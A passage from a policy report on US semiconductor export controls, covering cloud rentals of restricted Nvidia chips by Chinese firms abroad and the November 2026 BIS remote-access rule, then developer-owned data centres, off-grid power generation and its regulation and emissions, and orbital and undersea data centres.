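As of early December 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the chip security bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors it, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The published tests support Foster's view that a basic location check is possible, but they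 don't show that it would withstand a determined owner.

Nvidia also worries about losing sales, because foreign customers might distrust a chip that reports its location. Chinese authorities have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls. Such distrust could help Huawei win customers who do not want to break American rules or be supervised by America.

### What the controls cost

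Nvidia's direct loss was large but affordable. It wrote off $4.5 billion after the April 2025 restriction on the H20, and in October 2025 Huang said its share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. But its data-centre revenue had risen from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115.3 billion in the year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China usually goes to another buyer, so the loss would be greater if demand weakened.

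Enforcement is probably underfunded. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2024, while the servers in the Supermicro case were worth 13 times that. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still be too little. They suggest having accredited private auditors do some of the checking.

China's retaliation has harmed other industries more. On 3 December 2024, a day after new American restrictions on HBM, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe soon had to halt production.

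China's retaliation won concessions on chips. In July 2025 the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to the negotiations over magnets. In October China announced a rule covering foreign products that contained even small amounts of its rare earths, which closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. The two governments agreed to suspend for a year both that rule and a recent American expansion of export controls. China's hold on rare earth supplies had let it weaken the controls without replacing American chips.

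The longest-running argument is about whether the controls speed up Chinese independence. Huang and other critics say that banning Nvidia's chips gives Huawei a protected market, with the revenue and customers it needs to improve. Russia similarly built its own payment messaging system after Western politicians talked of cutting it off from SWIFT. But China started a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015, long before the October 2022 controls. Since then, however, it has added a third fund, worth $47.5 billion, in 2024, and Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia now have a reason to help Huawei fix its products.

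Huawei currently seems to be short of parts rather than customers, since it cannot meet the demand it already has. If so, selling more H200s to China would add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's output much, and banning them would not quickly help Huawei make more chips. Controls on memory and manufacturing equipment would also matter more than controls on finished chips. If China starts making HBM in volume, the critics' argument that bans help Huawei will become stronger, because Huawei could then meet extra demand by making more chips. But China's restrictions on the H20 suggest that its government is willing to give up some compute now to preserve domestic demand for Huawei's chips, whatever the United States allows.

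## 2023–2026: renting restricted chips through foreign data centres

A location check can show that a chip is still in Kuala Lumpur, but not who is using it. Until recently, American law generally allowed a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's B200 chips to rent them from a data centre in Malaysia and use them over the internet. This was because the data centre had bought the chips lawfully and the rental did not count as an export.

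In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing capacity, by storing customers' data or running programs for them on remote computers, fell outside the export controls (BIS 2009). BIS (2014) gave the same advice about online shops whose customers use software without downloading it. According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), the main condition is that the provider must not export controlled software or technology.

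On this view, an export happens when an object or a copy of some code leaves the country. A customer in Shanghai who sends data to a server in Virginia and gets an answer back has received neither. This view was reasonable for file storage and office software, but it fits AI chips badly because chip export controls are meant to deny China the chips' computing power, which renting provides.

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to ship advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the shipment is going. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, after its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left some doubt. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without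 a licence, but a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy them and rent them to the subsidiary. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the May guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had, but did not define the term.

### Chinese customers in Indonesia and Japan

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists the rentals that have become public. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. The next month Tencent, a Chinese internet company, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips, or $80,000 a chip. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in other South-East Asian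 data centres.

Nobody knows the total, because the parties did not have to report these contracts. Tan expects the South-East Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing power for five to seven years. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diversion, also rented chips in the region to Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Investigators therefore have to separate the firm's lawful service from its possible smuggling.

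Some of the demand would exist without export controls. ByteDance owns TikTok, which has many users in South-East Asia, and internet companies normally want servers near their users. But that does not explain why a Shanghai start-up would train financial models in Indonesia. The ban on importing the same chips into China is the more likely reason.

### Checking customers, or redefining an export

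The US government first treated cloud rentals as a computer crime problem. A January 2021 executive order directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed the detailed rules. By then they had a second purpose, and Access Partnership's *US Department of Commerce issues Proposed Rulemaking on Cybersecurity and AI* (2024) noted that they particularly concerned providers involved in training large AI models.

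This was a know-your-customer check much like a bank's. Each provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and login IP addresses, and would identify the customer's beneficial owners. According to the National Law Review, the proposal defined a beneficial owner as anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it.

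The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal covered an incoherent range of services, gave too little guidance on what would count as an adequate check, and ignored what providers can find out about customers. The last objection is serious when a provider sells through resellers, because the reseller may be the only company that deals with the user. The proposal covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but it would not have reached a Japanese or Indonesian company that owned its chips, and companies of that kind made the deals that later caused concern.

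BIS could also act more directly, by attaching conditions about remote users to the licences that some chip exports needed. Tan writes that it had not historically used this power to restrict cloud services. But according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the second Trump administration imposed customer checks case by case, in licences for the Middle East and in the rules for selling H200s to China. These conditions bound only exporters who needed a licence, and exporters did not need one to send chips to most of South-East Asia while the government declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

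Members of Congress preferred to change the definition. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreign persons' remote use of restricted chips as it controls shipments. The House passed an early version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Senate bill has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

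The bill would give BIS authority to write rules but not require any particular one. Even so, Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, told cloud companies to expect more work verifying customers and documenting transactions. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that the bill would probably slow AI development in the United States as well as among its adversaries. The bill's main advantage over chip export rules is that it would cover data centres in the United States. The Senate had not passed it when BIS acted on its own in November.

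### The rule of November 2026

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS did not ask for comments before issuing the 132-page document (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency considers whether to revise it.

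The rule controls how chips are used after export, without classifying renting them out as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the 2009 and 2014 position without entirely overturning it.

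Suppose a Japanese operator orders 2,000 B200s from a server maker and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Singapore whose parent is in Shenzhen. The headquarters test comes first. The rule covers any customer whose own headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The customer meets this test despite its Singapore address because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

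The rule applies above 12 million TPP. The 1,000 rented chips total about 36 million TPP, three times that threshold.

The operator can't escape the rule by putting 250 of the chips in each of four buildings if the buildings work together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips are counted across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one. Texas power companies had to cut every link to an interstate network to avoid federal regulation in 1935, because electricity mixes on connected lines. Computing work doesn't mix automatically between connected sites, so the drafters had to define which connections count.

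The server maker needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the planned rental at the time of the sale. In US export law, knowledge has long included awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. Under the rule, exporters and data centres are also expected to investigate who owns their customers. A server maker that ships 2,000 chips without asking who will use them is therefore taking a legal risk.

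If the operator first rents all its chips to Japanese banks and takes on the Chinese customer two years later, the server maker has done nothing wrong. The operator then has to get the licence itself, because the change of use brings the chips back under the rule. Morrison Foerster points out that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. The operator also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content.

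BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to these customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Chinese customers' contracts in South-East Asia run for up to seven years. By comparison, when Congress extended reserve requirements to non-member banks in 1980, it gave them eight years to adjust.

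Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals of this kind were legal. Operators who relied on the old advice may therefore face legal trouble over past rentals even if they stop now.

Commercial recommendation systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption depends on what the customer runs, which a data centre's operator cannot easily see. The chips that rank videos for ByteDance can also train its language models. An operator can probably tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, but recommendation systems need training too. The operator would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect what it runs, and cloud companies generally say they do not inspect customers'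 work.

The rule's second main part requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore keep importing chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The exemption covers only the destination requirement, so neither company may use new chips to serve large Chinese customers without a licence.

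INF Tech's data centre is in a listed country, but Tencent's is not. The Japanese provider can still buy chips for its other customers without a destination licence, but BIS can use the customer test to regulate the Tencent contract. The licence requirement in the five listed countries also lets BIS impose the customer checks that it had been imposing case by case elsewhere.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries that face a licence requirement to have advanced chips made abroad. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, and these designers now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Finally, the rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

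### How much 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. A customer can rent up to 758 H100s or 333 B200s without exceeding the threshold. Servers usually hold eight of these chips, so the practical limits are 94 H100 servers or 41 B200 servers.

| | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
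|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rental of H100s below the threshold | 758 | 12.0 million | 1.0 |
| Largest rental of B200s below the threshold | 333 | 12.0 million | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for training V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia, if the chips were B200s | 2,300 | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

The table treats the H800 as equal to the H100, because the two have basically the same processor. At Tencent's price, the largest rental of B200s below the threshold would cost about $27 million, compared with $1.2 billion for the whole deal. So the rule is aimed at large contracts, not small customers, which limits the burden on data centres.

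But the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, not for how long. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, a customer would need 154 days to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act places extra obligations on a model's developer. Chips run well below their peak speed during training, and at 40% of peak it would take about 13 months. That is too slow for a company trying to match the best American models, but it may be quick enough for one that wants a capable model for a particular purpose.

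Wiley's summary of the threshold refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies". The difference matters if, for example, ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 300 H100s in the same building, because each is well below the threshold but together they rent almost four times the threshold amount. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest.

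### Where customers can go next

A Chinese developer could rent from several unrelated data centres. If it connected them for a single training run, they might become linked data centres and lose the benefit of being separate. But much AI work does not need such a connection. A developer can test ideas, generate training data or run a finished model at each site independently. Each operator would see only its own part of the work and so would not know that the others existed.

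It could also try to mislead the operator. Tan points out that shell companies can hide who owns a customer and that virtual private networks can hide where it connects from. Using them this way would be evasion. But on its face, the headquarters test would no longer cover a company that actually moved its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore and had no Chinese parent, even if its founders and investors were all still Chinese. The 2024 proposal, with its 25% ownership test, would at least have made an American cloud company record who those owners were.

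A data centre could instead fill a hall with Huawei processors. The new control covers American-designed chips, so BIS would have much less hold over the customers there. Few operators could do this soon, because Huawei can't make enough chips for China itself. Tan says Chinese providers face a severe short-term shortage of domestic chips to export. For now, K, the extra cost of the substitute, is high enough to keep most foreign data centres with Nvidia. This is the main difference from the Eurodollar market, where a foreign bank with no American office could take dollar deposits without holding American reserves. A data centre with no American office still has to take BIS's views into account if it wants next year's chips.

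The easiest place for Chinese companies to move their rentals may be the United States itself. The new rule covers only exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to a chip shipped from a server maker in California to a data centre in Virginia. Tan notes that sales to companies operating in the United States are outside BIS's export powers even if the buyer has a foreign parent. In his view, restricting only rentals abroad would push Chinese companies towards American data centres. He thinks some probably use them already, but that most prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

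The US government might not mind this gap much, though it looks like a plain failure of the rule. A Chinese company training a model in Virginia would be using a building that American officials can visit and a provider that American courts can order to hand over records. But the company would still end up with the model, so if the aim is to slow China's progress, the Remote Access Security Act or something like it is necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round chip controls, and said the Act would require more customer checks.

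### The case against cloud controls

When Tan wrote in May 2026, the government had taken few steps to restrict cloud access, and he was undecided about whether it should. The basic argument for restriction is that banning the sale of a chip makes no sense if selling its output is allowed. Supporters also argue that rentals help Chinese AI companies compete with American ones, and that ending rentals would make permission to buy chips a better bargaining tool.

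However, renting from American cloud companies could show the US government what Chinese developers are working on, because US surveillance law allows it to obtain information about foreigners abroad from those companies. It would lose this source if the rentals stopped, as the US Treasury loses information when payments move off Swift. But the known deals in Indonesia and Japan give Washington less information than this argument suggests. Tencent signed with a Japanese provider, and the surveillance power Tan describes applies to American ones. Licence applications may also increase what BIS knows, since operators will have to tell it about large Chinese customers they previously had no duty to report.

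A related argument is that the United States could use cloud controls only once. It could have waited until Chinese AI became more threatening, then quickly cut off a large supply of computing power. Using the controls now gives up that option and gives China another reason to develop its own chips. China might also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Tan puts China's share of the world's magnet production at 93%. But waiting makes sense only if the supply would still matter later. Chinese companies could meanwhile have trained the models that the controls were meant to prevent, and better Huawei chips would have made a cut-off less effective.

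Tan also doubts that individual rentals are large enough to matter. He says INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an existing leading model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest models of 2026. But DeepSeek trained V3, which the American industry took seriously, on a cluster with well under half the TPP of INF Tech's.

Providers would bear much of the cost. They would have to check who owns each customer, watch for changes, apply for licences and turn away business. To avoid this work, an operator might buy Chinese chips when they became available, and its country might then adopt Chinese technical standards. Tan reports a forecast that South-East Asia's market for data-centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so providers could lose more business as the market grows. The rule reduces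 the cost somewhat by exempting recommendation systems and smaller rentals. Unless BIS grants it a licence, the Japanese provider still has to risk losing either a $1.2 billion contract or its future supply of chips.

Governments in the region also lose revenue and control. A data centre in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law, but BIS now in effect decides which large customers it may serve. Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. It can also put individual companies on its blacklist. The threat of these penalties gives a government such as Malaysia's equally strong reasons to help with enforcement and to look for another supplier.

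The rule does least to answer the objection that it would be hard to enforce. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already has trouble policing hardware exports. Smuggled servers have to be physically moved, and investigators have reconstructed several routes from shipping records. In a forbidden rental, the chips never move and would pass every location check. The evidence is in contracts, payments and login records held by the operator, which often has the most to lose from disclosing them.

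Still, if BIS finds out, an operator may lose access to new American chips as well as being fined. A data-centre company that can't buy new chips will soon lose its other customers. That threat should deter a large operator that buys every generation of Nvidia's products, but it is much weaker against a company set up to fill one building with chips, rent them to one customer for five years and then close.

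### First reactions

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step" and said it closed loopholes China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Other early comments were about who wrote the rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security advisers. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The Treasury was already at odds with the Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, over how slowly Commerce had acted against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The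 authorship matters for enforcement because BIS now has to interpret the rule, issue licences under it and police it, although two other parts of the government wrote it.

The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The two governments had a fragile trade truce, and China had won concessions on chip controls before. Case-by-case review lets the administration grant licences as part of a deal without changing the rule.

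Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster advises its clients to consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and on how the rule adds up linked data centres, so BIS may change both.

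## 2023–2026: private data centres, private power and pooled computers

The November 2026 rule applies to companies that send chips abroad or rent them out there. It barely covers a developer that trains models on its own chips in its own building in the United States. Some developers now generate their own electricity as well, and a few groups have trained models on computers scattered across several countries. In each case, a regulator loses a shared provider it might have worked through.

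### Developers that own their data centres

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, mostly on chips it designs. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have trained their leading models mainly at sites they built for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented data centre capacity, often from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which also develop models.

No public register records who owns the world's AI chips, so it is hard to say what share of leading compute its users own. Spending is the closest available proxy. The Uptime Institute's *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft planned to invest $635 billion to $660 billion in data centres in 2026. Oracle, CoreWeave and Equinix, which mainly serve other companies, planned $88 billion. The first four account for about 88% of the seven companies' total,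 but three of them rent out much of what they build, and the total leaves out xAI and every Chinese company.

A duty to check customers does not cover a developer that uses its own chips, because it has no customer to check. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by counting such a developer as a compute provider. The developer would then owe the duty, but it would be reporting on itself, with no independent observer. Google, for example, is both a cloud provider and an AI developer.

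The American executive order of October 2023 required anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing capacity to the Commerce Department. The threshold was a set of machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second, that could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second. In 16-bit operations, that is about 101,000 H100s. The first phase of Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, about 1% below the threshold, and xAI soon doubled it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

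Developers that own their data centres are in one respect easier to regulate than those that rent. A renter can quickly move its work to another cloud company, but an owner cannot move a building that cost billions of dollars to another country. Large sites are also easy to find. Colossus and a second site nearby have gas turbines with a capacity of 1,498 megawatts, nearly 60 times what a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs before cooling. A rule written for cloud companies does not cover compute that developers own, but a legislature could write one that does.

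### Private power, mostly for speed

Those turbines provide behind-the-meter power, which a customer generates on its own side of the utility's meter. Some sites that use it also draw on the public grid, and others have no grid connection.

In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, chief executive of the market-data firm Cleanview, counts 59 American data centres that plan about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, 92% of it announced since the start of 2025. About 2 gigawatts was running in mid-2026, most of it at xAI, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. He expects 5 to 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027, a wide range because permits keep causing delays.

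One of the largest off-grid projects is in Pecos County, West Texas, where developers plan up to 7.65 gigawatts of gas generation. Amazon confirmed in August 2026 that it was behind the site, according to Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*. In neighbouring Reeves County, Microsoft has a 20-year agreement to buy power from a planned Chevron plant, which Chevron expects to have a capacity of about 2.67 gigawatts, though some reports give 2. The plant will start without a connection to the local grid, according to Argus. The Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun, that Chevron would make its final investment decision by the end of the year, and that power was due in 2028. A larger gas plant, of 9.2 gigawatts, is planned in Ohio with the Japanese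 investor SoftBank, but it would connect to the grid.

Companies build private power mainly for speed, and escaping rules is mostly a side effect. A new data centre in northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. In Texas, large customers had asked ERCOT for about 226 gigawatts of connections by November 2025, up from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site that opened four years early would earn an extra $40 billion to $48 billion.

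Private power, however, is cheap even when it is wasteful. Crusoe, which builds data centres for OpenAI, ordered 1.21 gigawatts of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. The order cost about five weeks' revenue from the data centres the turbines could supply. Fuel and the rest of the plant cost more, but K is still small beside the cost of waiting. V is also lower during training, because an interrupted run can resume from its last saved copy, so a power cut costs the developer less than it would when customers are using the finished model.

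Developers' plans for their sites are the best evidence of their motives. Amazon says its Pecos County site will move to grid service when a connection is available. Meta's 366-megawatt plant in El Paso will run off-grid for five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect it. Another Meta plant, in Bowling Green, Ohio, is within a few hundred feet of a large substation. A company trying to avoid the grid's rules permanently would not plan to come under them in a few years.

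Rules still have some influence, especially in Texas. A state law of June 2025, Senate Bill 6, lets ERCOT disconnect customers larger than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress, and Thomas thinks it may have encouraged private generation. In July 2026 the state commission interpreted the law strictly for data centres that share a site with a generator and also use the grid. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that the emergency cuts ERCOT can order are not capped at the generator's capacity. ERCOT can order a data centre that uses 300 megawatts and has a 200-megawatt generator beside it to cut more than 200 megawatts, but it cannot order cuts at a data centre with no grid connection.

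On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection in Texas. Projects that fail to comply will be "denied connection to the Texas grid", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). This penalty does not affect a company that does not want a connection. The audit covers water use, public subsidies, effects on local communities and ownership, but state regulators told a House committee that month that they had no explicit authority over the community effects and would rely on developers' voluntary statements (Holland & Knight, 2026). ERCOT expected to finish in December and said it would approve no large data centres until after the November elections (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). The audit therefore adds to the delay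 that was already driving developers off the grid.

### Who regulates a private power plant

The Federal Power Act still gives FERC, the federal regulator, authority over sending power across state lines and selling it wholesale. A plant that supplies only the data centre next door does neither, so FERC has no rates to review. The states decide whether the plant's owner counts as a utility, and environmental agencies decide what the plant may emit.

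FERC has instead tried to speed up connections to the grid. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers within 60 days or propose new ones. The orders cover five subjects, including faster studies, on-site generation, new kinds of service for customers that can reduce their use, and ways to stop costs shifting to others. States still set retail prices and approve power plants. The orders did not change any grid operator's rules, and Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) reports that this cautious approach protects FERC from lawsuits for now.

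The operators filed their proposals in November. PJM, whose grid includes northern Virginia, proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That would shorten the wait, though a utility may still have to build lines afterwards. The orders do not cover ERCOT, so they will not help draw the Amazon and Microsoft projects onto the Texas grid. At the end of November, Allsup (2026), in *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, described the rules as more fractured than ever.

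States have mostly made it easier to leave the shared power system. MultiState (2025), which tracks legislation, lists laws passed in 2025 in Maryland, Ohio, Utah and West Virginia. In Utah, a large customer can buy power elsewhere if it and its utility don't agree on terms within 90 days. West Virginia lets data centres run in certified districts with their own small grids. Ohio removed barriers to self-generation and, according to Thomas, created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants with no public notice or hearing. New Hampshire went further by exempting off-grid suppliers from its utility laws, as Utility Dive reports. Similar proposals failed in Idaho, Oklahoma and Texas in 2025.

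Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a federal version in January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *DATA Act of 2026* (2026) would exempt new off-grid suppliers from the Federal Power Act, including its reliability standards. These suppliers could serve only new demand and could not connect to any other electricity system, even for backup. A supplier that connected would lose the exemption immediately. Texas utilities kept their switches open in 1935 to meet much the same condition. The ban on connecting does not suit Amazon or Meta, which want to connect later, but it would suit the planned Joule campus in Utah, which would generate all its own power. The bill had not moved past introduction as of June.

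The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supports such exemptions because private investors would pay for the new plants and serve customers under voluntary contracts. Utilities' other customers would not have to finance equipment for a data centre that might never open. This is a good argument about money, but it does not address pollution.

The bill would not change environmental law, because it covers only matters under FERC and the Department of Energy. Air permit rules apply to everyone, and developers have found them harder to avoid than electricity regulation. Microsoft's supplier Nebius has struggled to get a permit for a 400-megawatt plant in New Jersey. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant for a 2.45-gigawatt plant serving OpenAI and Oracle, whose data centre will probably miss its 2027 opening date. Off-grid plants still depend on pipelines, as HavenCo depended on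 English fuel and staff.

Private power does not hide a data centre either. Cleanview found many of its projects through air permits, which often name the turbines a developer will install, and checked the projects against satellite pictures. It linked Amazon to a site in Pecos County by matching construction permits to images of the site. An inspector looking for large AI clusters could use the same records.

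### What private plants cost other people

Texas has allowed the Pecos County plant to emit more than 33 million US tons (about 30 million tonnes) of greenhouse gases a year. The highest-emitting US power plant in 2024, a coal plant in Alabama, emitted just over 20 million tons. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the off-grid gas projects the firm tracks would raise emissions from US power generation by 20% to 33% if all were built, though many will not be.

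Most of that increase comes from new demand for electricity, which would also cause emissions if the grid supplied it. If the Pecos plant ran at full power all year and reached its permitted limit, it would emit about 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about a fifth more than the 2023 American grid average of about 0.37. The gap would widen as the grid adds wind, solar and batteries while the plant keeps burning gas. Amazon says it is exploring solar power and batteries at the site and still intends to reach net-zero emissions by 2040.

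Local pollution depends more on the equipment. The most efficient gas turbines are in short supply, so developers are buying smaller engines, some built for aircraft or ships. CTV News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* lists fine particles and nitrogen oxides among the pollutants from gas plants. Pomerantz reports that xAI ran turbines near Memphis without permits while it waited for a grid connection, and that the pollution fell hardest on mostly Black neighbourhoods. Companies in a hurry can break rules that apply to everyone, such as permit requirements, as well as avoid narrower ones.

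The effect on gas prices is harder to estimate. At its permitted limit, the Pecos plant would burn roughly 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, about 1.4% of American production. At the same rate per gigawatt, all 90 gigawatts on Cleanview's list would need about a sixth of American production, which would surely raise heating bills, but only 3.4% of that capacity is running or under construction. West Texas also has more gas than its pipelines can carry away, and local prices have often fallen below zero, so a plant that uses this surplus may have less effect on prices elsewhere. This argument will weaken if companies build more pipelines, and it never applied to Ohio.

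Amazon says that generating its own power "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families". That is probably true of network costs. Whether other customers would have been better off with Amazon on the grid depends on what its connection would have cost. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion a year on its network and sells 40 billion kilowatt-hours, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre adds 8 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it costs $200 million a year in new equipment, the network charge falls to about 4.6 cents for everyone. If it costs $600 million, the charge rises to about 5.4 cents. The break-even point is $400 million. Pomerantz argues that well-designed rules would make data centres lower other customers' charges, and that utilities, which profit from building, will resist those rules. He also reports that Alabama Power redacted the key terms of its data-centre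 contracts, so the public cannot check whether they raise or lower other customers' charges.

None of these calculations includes the harm that off-grid data centres could do during a winter storm. In 2021 the Texas gas system failed while the grid was short of power. An off-grid data centre that kept running through such a storm would compete with power stations for the remaining gas, and ERCOT could not order it to stop. Under Senate Bill 6, a grid-connected data centre would be switched off.

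### In orbit and under the sea

Some data centres already operate beyond the reach of ordinary utilities, but they are tiny. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. Google plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Satellites can draw on constant sunlight, but the difficulties include shedding heat without air or water and repairing chips that fail.

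Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise private companies' activities in space. A satellite also needs a launch licence and radio frequencies. Its operator would be under firmer government control than HavenCo was, at least until some country began registering satellites without scrutiny, as some do with ships.

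Companies have put data centres under the sea for cheap cooling. Microsoft sank 864 servers off Orkney in 2018, recovered them two years later and has since ended the project. The Chinese company Highlander has put commercial modules on the seabed off Hainan. Both projects have used coastal waters and cables to the shore, so the coastal state's law applies to them as it would on land.

### Training on scattered computers

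If developers could train a large model on small groups of machines in many places, there would be no single big site for a cloud company or an inspector to find. Communication between the machines makes this difficult. In the usual method, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different examples. After every step, the groups average the changes they have computed for the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

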